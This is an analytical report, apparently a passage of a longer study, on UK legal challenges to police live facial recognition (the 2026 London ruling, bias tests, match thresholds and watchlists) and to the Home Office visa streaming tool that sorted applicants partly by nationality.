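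| Protective security | In and around critical infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a threat | Similar groups, plus people with terrorism or explosives convictions, among others |
| Specific intelligence | Where intelligence suggests that an eligible person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, some supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people, some victims of serious crime |

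To find crime hotspots, the force divides London into fixed hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes there over three years, the harm they did and the number of days with a crime, then adjusts the score to account for neighbouring hexagons. A small area qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for its local command area.

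An officer who wants to use the cameras must apply in writing, and an authorising officer must refuse unless the use is proportionate. That depends on whether the cameras are likely to achieve a permitted aim, whether something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit justifies the interference with people's rights. Hospitals, schools, places of worship and polling stations need special care. The more people the cameras affect, the harder it is to justify using them, so on this point the force's rules are stricter than the test the Court of Appeal applied in *Bridges*.

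### Why the London policy was lawful

Holgate and Farbey held that a power fails the test if officers can use it arbitrarily, out of what an earlier judge had called "whim, caprice, malice, predilection", but not merely because it is broad.

The definition of a hotspot lets officers rely on crime data, intelligence or "operational experience". The claimants argued that hotspots chosen by experience were "opaque and entirely subjective", Computer Weekly reported. The judges disagreed, taking the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of policing London, which still had to indicate that crime in the area was in the top quarter.

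The claimants had a better point about the link between people and places. They said a man who lives and offends in south-west London could be on a list for cameras in the north-east. The force's barrister conceded that suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders could be on the hotspot lists without any connection to the area. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal had criticised South Wales Police for not requiring safeguards such as reasonable grounds to expect the people on the list at the location. The London judges did not think this safeguard essential, because they found the other limits in the policy before them, including the proportionality assessment, sufficient.

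The judges also reasoned that if the police are already using the cameras to look for some people, adding names to the list does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by. This is doubtful, because every extra name is another face that a passer-by might resemble. Their own judgment cites National Physical Laboratory tests that found a false positive identification rate of about 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Those tests used a threshold of 0.6, which the force has since raised, but a longer list still gives the software more chances to make a false match. Watchlists in South Wales held 400 to 800 people, while those in London averaged 15,537 in the eight months after the new policy took effect.

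### The evidence the court refused

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, had estimated for the claimants that the hotspot rules covered 85% of the police district, with 47% inside a possible crime hotspot and another 38% within reach of one. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the force, objected that he had included back gardens and the River Thames. In the force's own model, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where officers could put cameras covered 7.6%. Utley then counted only roads and paths and arrived at 62%.

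These last two figures conflict less than they seem to. Utley's 62% is a share of London's roads and paths and includes the access routes, while the force's 7.6% is a share of all London, most of which is land where a police van could not park. An area can also meet the definition through either its level of crime or the rise in crime, so nearly half of London could qualify if different areas pass each test.

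The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because they saw no inherent link between the area a policy covers and its lawfulness. The claimants said that the force could pick almost any crowded place, but they had not asked Utley to study crowds. The judges added that expert evidence is rarely needed in judicial review. They were probably right for this ground, since the size of the area a policy covers doesn't show how clear its rules are. Utley's figures would have mattered far more in an argument about proportionality.

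The court also refused to consider whether officers had used one watchlist at several locations, because the claimants had challenged only the policy's wording and not how officers applied it. The force's records contained lists of identical length for different places, and the judges agreed this was unlikely to be a coincidence.

### What the claimants did not argue

The claimants neither argued that the policy was disproportionate nor relied on the equality duty. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that they raised concerns about ethnic minority areas but did not develop those concerns into a separate legal challenge. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could lack the quality of law, but found the submissions on this point insufficient.

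William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, calls this a missed opportunity. An equality claim about the software would have been harder than in *Bridges*, because the Metropolitan Police had commissioned tests for differences by race and sex. A claim about where officers use the cameras might have had a better chance, since those tests could not show which neighbourhoods the police scan most.

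Page reported in May 2026 that Thompson intended to appeal. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the force, called the ruling "a significant and important victory for public safety", according to Twickenham Nub News.

### Can a force write itself into compliance?

Under the London policy, officers cannot add people to a watchlist merely because they are of interest, or use the cameras in an area unless it is a crime hotspot or they have a security operation or specific intelligence to justify it. People can also rely on these rules in court, because English courts generally expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. A claimant with evidence that officers had reused watchlists without regard to local crime could bring a case that was not available against South Wales Police in 2017, when no such rule existed.

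Critics can reply that the force wrote these limits and can rewrite them. It chose the top quarter of areas, and the judges said that the difference between a quarter and a tenth had nothing to do with arbitrariness. On that logic, a force could choose the top half. A clear rule allowing cameras to scan every street all day would be foreseeable, and only a proportionality challenge could stop it. The barristers' blog Panopticon concluded from the judgment that public bodies can most easily defend processes that rest on "detailed, careful policies". A body could follow that advice by restricting what its staff may do, or merely by drafting its policies better.

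The watchlist figures give the critics some support. The force's watchlists contained about 10,000 to 17,000 names in 2023 and 2024, and 13,419 to 19,199 between September 2024 and May 2025, so the new criteria do not seem to have shortened them. Over that later period, the police found on average about six people for every 10,000 names.

Neither court required rules about the match threshold, although it affects how many innocent people the software flags. The High Court in *Bridges* thought the law did not need to fix the setting, and the Court of Appeal did not include it among the gaps. The Metropolitan Police raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, weeks before the new policy began. False alerts then fell from 2.1% of alerts in the months before the policy to none of 453 in the rest of that year. The higher threshold probably explains much of the change, so the drop in false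 alerts is weak evidence that the written rules protected anyone.

Together, the two judgments make it difficult to challenge wide use of the cameras. Courts consider how widely the cameras are used when they assess proportionality, and under *Bridges* the effect on each passer-by carries almost no weight. The best remaining argument is the Court of Appeal's suggestion that a challenge to a general measure might take account of everyone affected. Thompson and Carlo challenged such a measure but did not make this argument, so no court has yet tested it on facial recognition.

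Holgate and Farbey also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, south London, because that would be speculation. Two months later the force said it would mount cameras on street fixtures such as lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Page argues that the force must amend its policy, which deals mainly with mobile cameras, before fixed ones spread.

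## Police facial recognition since 2020: test results, settings and use

In the six years after the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Bridges*, British police forces wrote longer assessments of facial recognition, paid for better tests and scanned many more faces. The tests are the best evidence on whether the software treats racial groups differently, but the police have responded to them inconsistently. In one case, police chiefs raised a match threshold because the software was biased, then restored the old setting a month later.

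### Documents and rules

The clearest change is in the paperwork. South Wales Police wrote a single equality impact assessment in 2017, which raised no concerns. Essex Police is on its fourth version since April 2023. Its *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists nine sources of evidence, records meetings with ethics committees and discusses race, age, sex and disability separately. Some of it is padding, such as a consultation entry for a talk to thirty school pupils on work experience. Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who wrote it, also authorises the force's use of the cameras, so he is assessing his own operations. Even so, a judge asking whether the force had tried to find out about bias would have plenty of evidence to consider.

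The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, publishes guidance on facial recognition cameras for all forces, but practice still varies. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wrote in November that he had recently seen forces use live cameras in different ways (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). Three months earlier, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had urged forces to follow its recommendations on data governance (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026).

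### Testing the live cameras

*Bridges* left police forces free to test their software on people whose race and sex they knew. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran such a test for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the method. The laboratory recruited and photographed 405 people, mostly acting extras, with some police cadets as young as 12. On five days that summer they walked past police cameras on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus and on Queen Street in Cardiff, where the police had first scanned Edward Bridges. An estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked past.

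The police left the volunteers off their watchlists so that officers would not stop them. Staff later replayed the footage against two test lists. They used one, which contained the volunteers, to measure how often the software found people it should find. They used the other to measure how often it mistook a volunteer for someone else. That list contained about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. False matches are rare, so to get enough to compare groups, Mansfield used a list about 20 times longer than any the police had used.

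At a threshold of 0.6, the software found the volunteers 89% of the time. It did best with Asian women and worst with Black women, but the differences by race and sex were small enough to be due to chance. It did significantly worse with people under 20, finding 83% of them, partly because the cadets in that group came on the busiest day and taller people blocked the camera's view of them.

The number of false matches depended on the threshold. At 0.64 and above there were none. At 0.62 the software wrongly matched one volunteer, and at 0.6 it wrongly matched seven. At 0.58 and 0.56 it made more errors, wrongly matching significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones. Mansfield recommended that the police use 0.6 or above where they could. He later told MPs he believed they had not used the lower settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial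 recognition*.

POST says the study showed no difference in performance between population groups, which is too favourable. Big Brother Watch (2023) said the study confirmed significant race and sex biases, which the police can reduce by choosing the right settings. On race, Big Brother Watch's account is closer to what Mansfield found.

The result at 0.6 is also weaker than it sounds, because Mansfield counted the software as fair whenever a difference between groups was not statistically significant, which is an easy test to pass when there are few errors. Of the 379 volunteers who were Asian, Black or white, 111 were Black. If four of the seven volunteers with false matches were Black, the rate for Black volunteers would be about three times the rate for the others. The difference would still not be significant, because chance alone would put four or more Black people among the seven about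 one time in nine. The low total is better evidence for the police than the lack of a significant difference, since the software wrongly matched only seven people out of 405, even against 178,000 photographs.

### How far *Bridges* caused the test and the setting

The dates suggest that the ruling had some influence. The Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding for the study in August 2021, a year after the judgment, and Jennings describes the testing as coming "after the Bridges case". According to Science & Technology in Policing, the plan was designed to find effects of race, age and sex, which South Wales Police had failed to look for.

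The police also had reasons other than *Bridges* to test facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police was not a party to that case. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that some misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men, ID Tech Wire reports. South Wales Police had commissioned academic work on bias before it lost the case. *Bridges* probably made it hard for either force to continue without a proper test, though some test might well have happened anyway.

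The judges had little influence on the setting. NEC, which makes the software, had already made 0.6 the default, so the study gave the police a reason not to go lower. The Metropolitan Police's increase to 0.64 in July 2024 is better evidence that testing affects settings, because 0.64 was the lowest threshold at which Mansfield reported no false matches, though the force may have had other reasons for choosing it.

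NEC's new version of the software probably made more difference than any choice of threshold. In earlier tests, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 people, the software found 72% of the people it should have and wrongly matched about one passer-by in 1,000. The version Mansfield tested, with a list of 10,000, found 89% and wrongly matched about one in 6,000. If false matches rise in proportion to the length of the list, as Mansfield assumes, and the earlier tests used similar settings, the false match rate per name fell by a factor of 15 to 30, an improvement no court had ordered.

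South Wales Police cited the study to justify restarting live facial recognition, according to ID Tech Wire. The Metropolitan Police said the study gave them the confidence to resume using the technology, Biometric Update reported.

### A bigger gap in the Police National Database

Investigators search the Police National Database with a suspect's photograph, using software from Cognitec. A false match harms someone else in the database, usually of the same race and sex as the person in the photograph, who may become a suspect.

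The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software on 401 of the same volunteers. Staff ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not. The software's thresholds are on a different scale from NEC's, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | False matches, white | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
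|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.8, 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database, about one in 18, returned somebody else. This almost never happened in searches for white people. The ratio between the two rates, about 140 to one, is very imprecise because the standard error of the rate for white people is as large as the rate itself, as would be expected if a single volunteer accounted for all the false matches among white people. But the gap between the two rates is far too large to be chance.

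Raising the threshold can increase the ratio between groups' false positive rates. The rate for Black people is about four times the rate for white people at 0.7 and about 140 times at 0.8, although every group's rate is much lower at 0.8. A law that limited only the ratio would push the police towards 0.7, the more harmful setting.

The laboratory also estimated whose photographs would come up if the police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top matches, although they are about 1% of those arrested in the three racial groups. White men would make up 29% of the wrong top matches, although they are 69% of those arrested.

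### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the events from police documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024, the chiefs learned from an earlier review by the laboratory that the software suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The council acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

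The fall from 56% to 14% in searches returning a possible match does not show how many correct matches were lost, because a possible match is not necessarily the right person. In the laboratory's 2025 test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than nine in ten false matches and lost fewer than two in a hundred correct ones. The loss in police use would be larger, because the test photographs were mostly clear, whereas police often have only a dark or blurred picture, and the software's scores change with image quality. The police have not published the crucial figure, which is how many of the lost matches were correct. Forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST. If all of them used the national database, the lower threshold produced a possible suspect in over 100,000 more searches a year.

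The decision would be hard to challenge under the duty to consider. The chiefs knew about the bias, tried a remedy, looked at its drawbacks for the police and changed their minds. Under *Bracking* and *Bridges*, that kind of weighing is left to the public body if it is rigorous, so a claimant would have to show that it was not. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. He may be right, but a claim under the ban on discrimination would be more promising, because the police would have to justify the gap itself.

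Regulators also had no chance to object. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says it heard of the bias only in the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". POST reports that police wrongly arrested an Asian man in January 2026 in a case involving retrospective facial recognition.

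By the time the Home Office published the laboratory's results, it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The police chiefs had also updated their equality assessments by then, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. But the Home Office and the chiefs then refused to tell the journalists what threshold the police were using, so outsiders could not check whether the police had changed the setting as well as the assessments.

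The intended lasting remedy is an algorithm that the Home Office has bought from another company, Idemia, for a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same set of photographs, and the Home Office said it had no statistically significant bias. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to have it working in 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office said forces could begin to roll it out "from next year". So more than two years after the chiefs learned of the bias, the police are apparently still searching with the old software. Upgrading that software may have been a faster fix. The database was running version 5.5 when Cognitec had reached 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report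 reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

### Essex: a threshold from another company's test

Essex Police uses Corsight's live facial recognition software, but an earlier version of the force's equality impact assessment took the match threshold from tests of NEC's software. The National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, and Jennings now accepts that each threshold is specific to the software.

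Corsight had given the force some American test results for its software. In a 2022 test by the US standards institute, the software wrongly matched 11 in 10,000 pairs of photographs of Black women and 5 in 10,000 pairs of photographs of white women. Jennings presents this as a gap of 6 in 10,000, the smallest of any algorithm tested at the time, but the rate for Black women was also more than twice the rate for white women.

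In February 2025 University of Cambridge researchers tested Essex Police's system for the force, using 188 actors. At the force's threshold of 55 on a scale of 1 to 100, the software identified only about half of the people it should have found. It identified men more often than women, and Black people more often than white people, the latter by about ten percentage points. The researchers found no difference between groups in wrong identifications, and suggested that the force could safely lower its threshold.

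The National Physical Laboratory (2026) got a much more favourable result when it ran the Corsight software on the dataset it had collected in 2022 to test NEC's product. With a watchlist of 18,000, the software identified 89% of the people on the list and wrongly matched one passer-by in 5,700. Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports that differences between groups were not significant at thresholds of 55 and 63, but Jennings notes that they were significant at 50 and below.

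The two results need not conflict. The laboratory used footage from five bright summer days, four of them in central London, while the Cambridge researchers tested in February with the force's own equipment. Within the laboratory's footage, the share of people found ranged from 84% at one location to 93% at another. The Cambridge test is probably the better guide to how the system performs in Essex.

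The force also had reason to suspect missed matches from its own deployment in Southend on 19 October 2024. The software raised five alerts, one of them wrong. When officers replayed the footage at a threshold of 40, it flagged four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist, although the officers could not be certain. If those four were real matches, the live system had found four people on the watchlist and missed at least four, which fits the Cambridge figure.

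If software finds Black suspects more often than white ones, and equal numbers of each walk past, officers will stop more of the Black suspects and more of the white suspects will escape. It is not obvious that this is unfair to anyone, since everyone the software correctly finds is on the watchlist and the police have grounds to look for them. The laboratory gives most weight to error rates for innocent people, because a wrong alert can lead to a police stop, but those rates would not reveal this difference.

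After the Cambridge report, Essex Police paused its cameras, consulted its ethics committee and asked Corsight to reduce the difference. Corsight changed the software and said that it had reduced the difference. Jennings cites the company's confirmation as evidence of the improvement, although the Court of Appeal had held in *Bridges* that a supplier's assurances were not enough. The revised assessment keeps the threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, had told the force that the results did not support raising it, because officers would miss offenders. He thought the force could lower it to 51, but said that finding 1.7% more people might not be worth the extra false alarms.

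The force has changed other settings in response to mistakes on the street. It had three wrong alerts in nine days in August 2025 and paused the cameras then too. One watchlist photograph was only 1.9 kilobytes, and another showed a missing child from the side. The software now rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide, and it waits until a passer-by's face reaches 60 pixels, up from 50, before trying to match it. A higher threshold would not have prevented the error with the missing child, because that match scored 75.

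### Use

South Wales Police had scanned perhaps 500,000 faces by the end of 2018. In 2024, forces in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million, and by March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using live facial recognition, according to POST. Essex Police alone has since reported scanning 2.6 million.

| | London, 2024–25 | Essex, August 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | 2,586,230 |
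| Alerts | 2,077 | About 350 |
| Wrong alerts | 10 | 4 |
| Arrests | 962 | 120 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | About 3,500 | About 21,600 |
| Typical watchlist | About 15,500 | About 2,000 |

Police in London make about six times as many arrests per face scanned as police in Essex. The likely explanation is that London's watchlists are nearly eight times as long, though Essex's software may also be missing more people. Forces therefore have a practical reason to lengthen their lists, even though longer lists also produce more false matches.

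Police now use fixed cameras as well as vans. The Home Office reports that cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the area recorded 10.5% less crime than the year before. Without figures for similar areas, it is impossible to tell how much of that fall the cameras caused. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the conditions imposed on them. A false match rate does not measure the effect of these stops on the other 79, because the software identified them correctly.

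The government is paying £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans. POST reports that immigration officers plan to use more live facial recognition at ports. No ruling since *Bridges* has reduced the number of people the police may scan. The pauses in South Wales, London and Essex were temporary, and the forces in South Wales and London cited a test result as a reason to start again.

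### The government's plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government responded to a consultation on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute with specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to monitor and enforce them. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government also wants systems to be properly evaluated, based on sound science and kept under review. The Police Reform Bill will include these plans.

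| Proposal | What would breach it | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing for bias by age, gender and race | Using technology without testing it | Process, unless the law also sets a pass mark |
| Continuing review | Letting the review lapse | Process |
| Use that is proportionate and led by intelligence | Scanning where officers have no reason to think wanted people could be present | Partly outcome: paperwork cannot excuse a disproportionate use |
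| Code of practice | Depends on what the code requires | Open |

The new enforcement body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a police force that breaks the rules from using the technology. An injunction is stronger than the declaration in *Bridges*, which recorded that the police had acted unlawfully but did not order them to stop.

The rule on use could also change how the police write watchlists. In the 2026 London case, the judges accepted a policy that let officers list some suspects without reason to think they would be nearby. The government now says the police should use the cameras only when they believe wanted people could be present. In a city of nine million people, an officer can say that almost anyone "could be" present. If Parliament wrote "are likely to be" instead, the lists would be shorter.

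A duty to test for bias would close the gap that *Bridges* exposed, and continuing review would help with the doubt that *Enfield* raised about whether public bodies must keep monitoring. Neither would have stopped the police chiefs from choosing the more biased setting in October 2024, after they had read an independent test. To prevent that choice, the law would have to limit the results themselves, for example by setting a maximum false match rate for every group at the threshold the police use. With a 1% limit, the national database software would fail at a threshold of 0.8. It would also fail at 0.85, where the rate for Black women is 1.2%. It would pass at 0.9, but would then miss about 8% of the people it should find, even in good photographs. The government has announced no such limit.

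Webster welcomed the plan but said it leaves open how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable, how national standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money. The code would create an outcome duty if it set a maximum error rate. If it only required forces to carry out an evaluation and take account of it, the police could lawfully repeat their October 2024 decision.

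## The ban on discrimination: the Home Office visa streaming tool

Edward Bridges could not rely on the Equality Act's ban on discrimination, because nobody knew whether the police cameras treated any group worse than another. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a British charity, had better evidence when it sued the Home Office in June 2020, because the Home Office had admitted in a letter that its software for sorting visa applications took account of nationality. The Home Office withdrew the software about two months after JCWI sued, before any court had heard the case.

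### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, disability or race. The Act defines race to include nationality, colour and ethnic or national origin, and the ban covers public services such as deciding visa applications. An official who asks Sudanese applicants for more documents than Canadians in the same circumstances discriminates directly, even if the official means no harm and has written a thorough assessment. With few exceptions, having a good reason for the difference is not a defence.

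Indirect discrimination occurs when a body applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule puts people who share a characteristic at a disadvantage. A fast lane for applicants who have recently visited Europe would probably have this effect, because people from poorer countries are less likely to have been there. But the body can defend such a rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

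The bans on direct and indirect discrimination are both outcome duties, but claimants prove breaches differently. The direct ban forbids the different treatment itself, which may be visible in a system's design. To prove indirect discrimination, a claimant has to show that a group did worse, which usually takes data. The defence of justification also brings the indirect ban closer to a reasonable-steps duty, because a body will struggle to justify a rule if a less harmful one could have achieved its aim.

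### Red, amber and green

*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) gives the best account of the streaming tool. David Bolt was the independent inspector of borders and immigration, and his team visited two of the offices where officials decided applications. The Home Office had been introducing the tool since 2015. Staff entered an application, and the tool used a series of yes/no questions to assign it a colour.

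| Rating | Meaning | Decisions expected per officer per day, Croydon | Visit visa applications, Croydon, January–February 2017 | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low risk | 75 | 13,560 | 96.4% |
| Amber | Medium risk, or evenly balanced evidence | 35 | 3,662 | 81.1% |
| Red | High risk, with a greater likelihood of refusal | 25 | 6,421 | 48.6% |

In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, these targets allow six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Officials also made extra checks on amber and red applications, such as verifying documents, telephoning employers or interviewing the person the applicant planned to visit. The tool was sensitive to small changes. When staff in Croydon temporarily deleted a single question, some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber.

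Managers mostly reviewed decisions that went against the rating, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one, so an officer who agreed with the tool usually faced no check. Bolt warned that officers might look for evidence that confirmed the colour, and that the tool risked becoming "a de facto decision-making tool".

According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and the tool automatically rated applications from people of those nationalities red. Other nationalities could count towards a red or amber rating in combination with other factors. Computer Weekly's *Home Office drops ‘racist’ visa algorithm* reported that the Home Office admitted it had a list of riskier countries but would not name them. Applicants from a listed country therefore had no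 way of knowing that nationality was the reason for the extra questions.

### Whether the tool learned

It is more accurate to call the tool a set of rules that officials revised with statistics than a system that used reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. UK Human Rights Blog groups it with reinforcement learning systems, but nothing in Bolt's account fits this. Staff updated the yes/no questions using intelligence and feedback from decision makers, and offices abroad could customise them. Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*, a written answer to Parliament for the Home Office, said that the tool did not use artificial intelligence at all.

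The label matters because it misidentifies where the feedback occurred. The blog is right that past decisions affected later ones, but they did so through the list of nationalities. Officials put a country on the list if its nationals had a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying, working without permission and having a visa application refused. An office using paper files could have produced the same feedback.

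### How a country could get stuck on the list

Suppose 10,000 people a year apply from each of two countries, A and B, and the applicants are equally genuine. Officials refuse 12% of applications under ordinary scrutiny and 30% of those rated red. A country goes on the list if officials refused more than 20% of its applications in the previous year.

In the first year, a dishonest visa agent in country A submits 1,000 applications with forged bank statements, and officials refuse them all. They also refuse 1,080 (12%) of the other 9,000 applications. By the second year, the agent has gone out of business.

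| Year | Refusals, country A | Refusals, country B | Country A's rating the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,080 | 1,200 | Red, because 20.8% is over the limit |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1,200 | Red, because 30% is over the limit |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,200 | Red, for the same reason |

Without the list, country A would have had 1,200 refusals in the second year, the same as country B. The list adds 1,800 refusals every year, and these keep country A on it long after the forgeries have stopped.

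Even if closer scrutiny found real problems and the extra refusals were all correct, as the Home Office could argue, country A would look riskier only because officials had looked harder at its applicants. The applicants from both countries are equally genuine, so if 1,800 people from country A deserved those refusals, another 1,800 from country B got visas that officials should have refused.

Whether the loop continues depends on how much red ratings raise the refusal rate. If they raised it from 12% to only 18%, country A would drop off the list after a year. Outsiders could not check which example was closer to the truth, because the real criteria and the refusals for each listed country were secret. Officials could have avoided the problem by counting only what people did after arriving, as a share of visas granted, but this would have needed reliable records of who had left the country.

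### What the claimants argued

JCWI sued with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on the use of technology. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a note from the claimants' barristers, sets out two main grounds. The first was that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race by taking account of nationality. The second was that the feedback loop made the tool irrational, because listing a nationality helped to cause the high refusal rates that justified the listing. UK Human Rights Blog reports a third complaint, that the Home Office had not carried out the legally required data protection impact assessment.

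The claimants also relied on a 2004 case about Prague Airport, according to EIN's *JCWI and technology campaign group Foxglove launch legal challenge*. In that case the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that British immigration officers at the airport had racially discriminated against Roma travellers by treating them less favourably than others. JCWI regarded the streaming tool as a modern version of the same practice.

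The Home Office said that the tool complied with the Equality Act and that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. The second claim was central to its defence because of the limits on what a minister had authorised. The Act allows a minister to authorise officials to treat people differently by nationality in immigration matters, but the minister here had permitted only a "more rigorous examination" of applications from listed nationalities. That covered the red ratings if they only made officials look more closely, but probably not if they also made officials more inclined to refuse.

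The claimants pointed out that officials granted nearly all green applications but fewer than half of red ones. A tool that accurately picked out poor applications would produce the same gap, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Grant rates also did not always follow the ratings. Among applications to settle in Britain, Croydon granted 72% of those rated red and only 62.5% of those rated amber. Bolt's interviews helped the claimants more, because managers appeared to defend decisions his inspectors disputed by citing the rating. According to UK Human Rights Blog, Foxglove said Bolt had found that the tool had become a de facto decision-maker, but he had described this only as a risk.

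The authorisation was not a defence to the irrationality claim. Even if a minister may lawfully single out some nationalities, the method of choosing them still has to be rational, and it was hard to defend a method that counted refusals caused by the choice itself.

### The letter of 3 August 2020

Government lawyers told the claimants in a letter on 3 August 2020 that the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, would suspend the tool from 7 August, "pending a redesign of the process" (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). They said the redesign did not mean she accepted the allegations, but that she would consider the use of nationality and unconscious bias "with an open mind". In the meantime, officials would ignore nationality and sort applications by personal attributes, such as previous travel. The lawyers invited the claimants to withdraw their case.

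The Home Office promised to finish the redesign by 30 October 2020 and to carry out new equality and data protection impact assessments. According to Monckton Chambers, the Home Office also agreed to disclose those assessments. EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* reports that JCWI's legal policy director, Chai Patel, said the decision "effectively concedes the claim". The Home Office told the Guardian that it did not accept the allegations, and no judge ruled on the tool.

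### How nationality came back

For the next 15 months, officials checked most visit visa applications against four criteria. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, a report by Bolt's successor, lists them:

- The applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of European countries, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income.
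- The applicant, or whoever was paying, had been in work for the past two years.
- The applicant planned to stay for less than a month.

Applications from people who met at least three criteria went to a junior official as "non-complex", and all others went to a more senior official as "complex".

None of these criteria mentions nationality, but they favour people from rich countries. Suppose two people in steady jobs each plan a two-week trip costing £1,500. An Indian engineer who lives in Germany and earns £50,000 meets all four criteria. An accountant who lives in Nigeria, earns the equivalent of £9,000 and has never been to Europe meets only two, so his application would be classed as complex. The claimants could have argued that this was indirect discrimination, and the Home Office would have had to justify it. The interim system also still depended partly on nationality, because it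 exempted Chinese tour groups and people eligible for an electronic waiver, which was open to citizens of a few Gulf states.

The Home Office revised the system on 30 October 2021, exactly a year after its deadline for the redesign, and brought back a list of nationalities under a new ministerial authorisation. In November it introduced the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), a database that compares applications with "risk profiles". By the end of 2022 there were 42 profiles. One treated four nationalities as low risk, and the other 41 marked applications from 21 nationalities as complex if they also matched other criteria. Neal found that only the low-risk profile relied on nationality alone, which made CARS more selective than the old list.

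Some profiles were still very broad. One covered everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre, because about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Officials gave the other 94% or so extra scrutiny as well, although the profile did not specify what to check.

Of the applications received on 1 November 2022, officials decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. The senior officials had a target of 25 decisions a day, the same as Croydon had set for red applications.

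### What inspectors found in the offices

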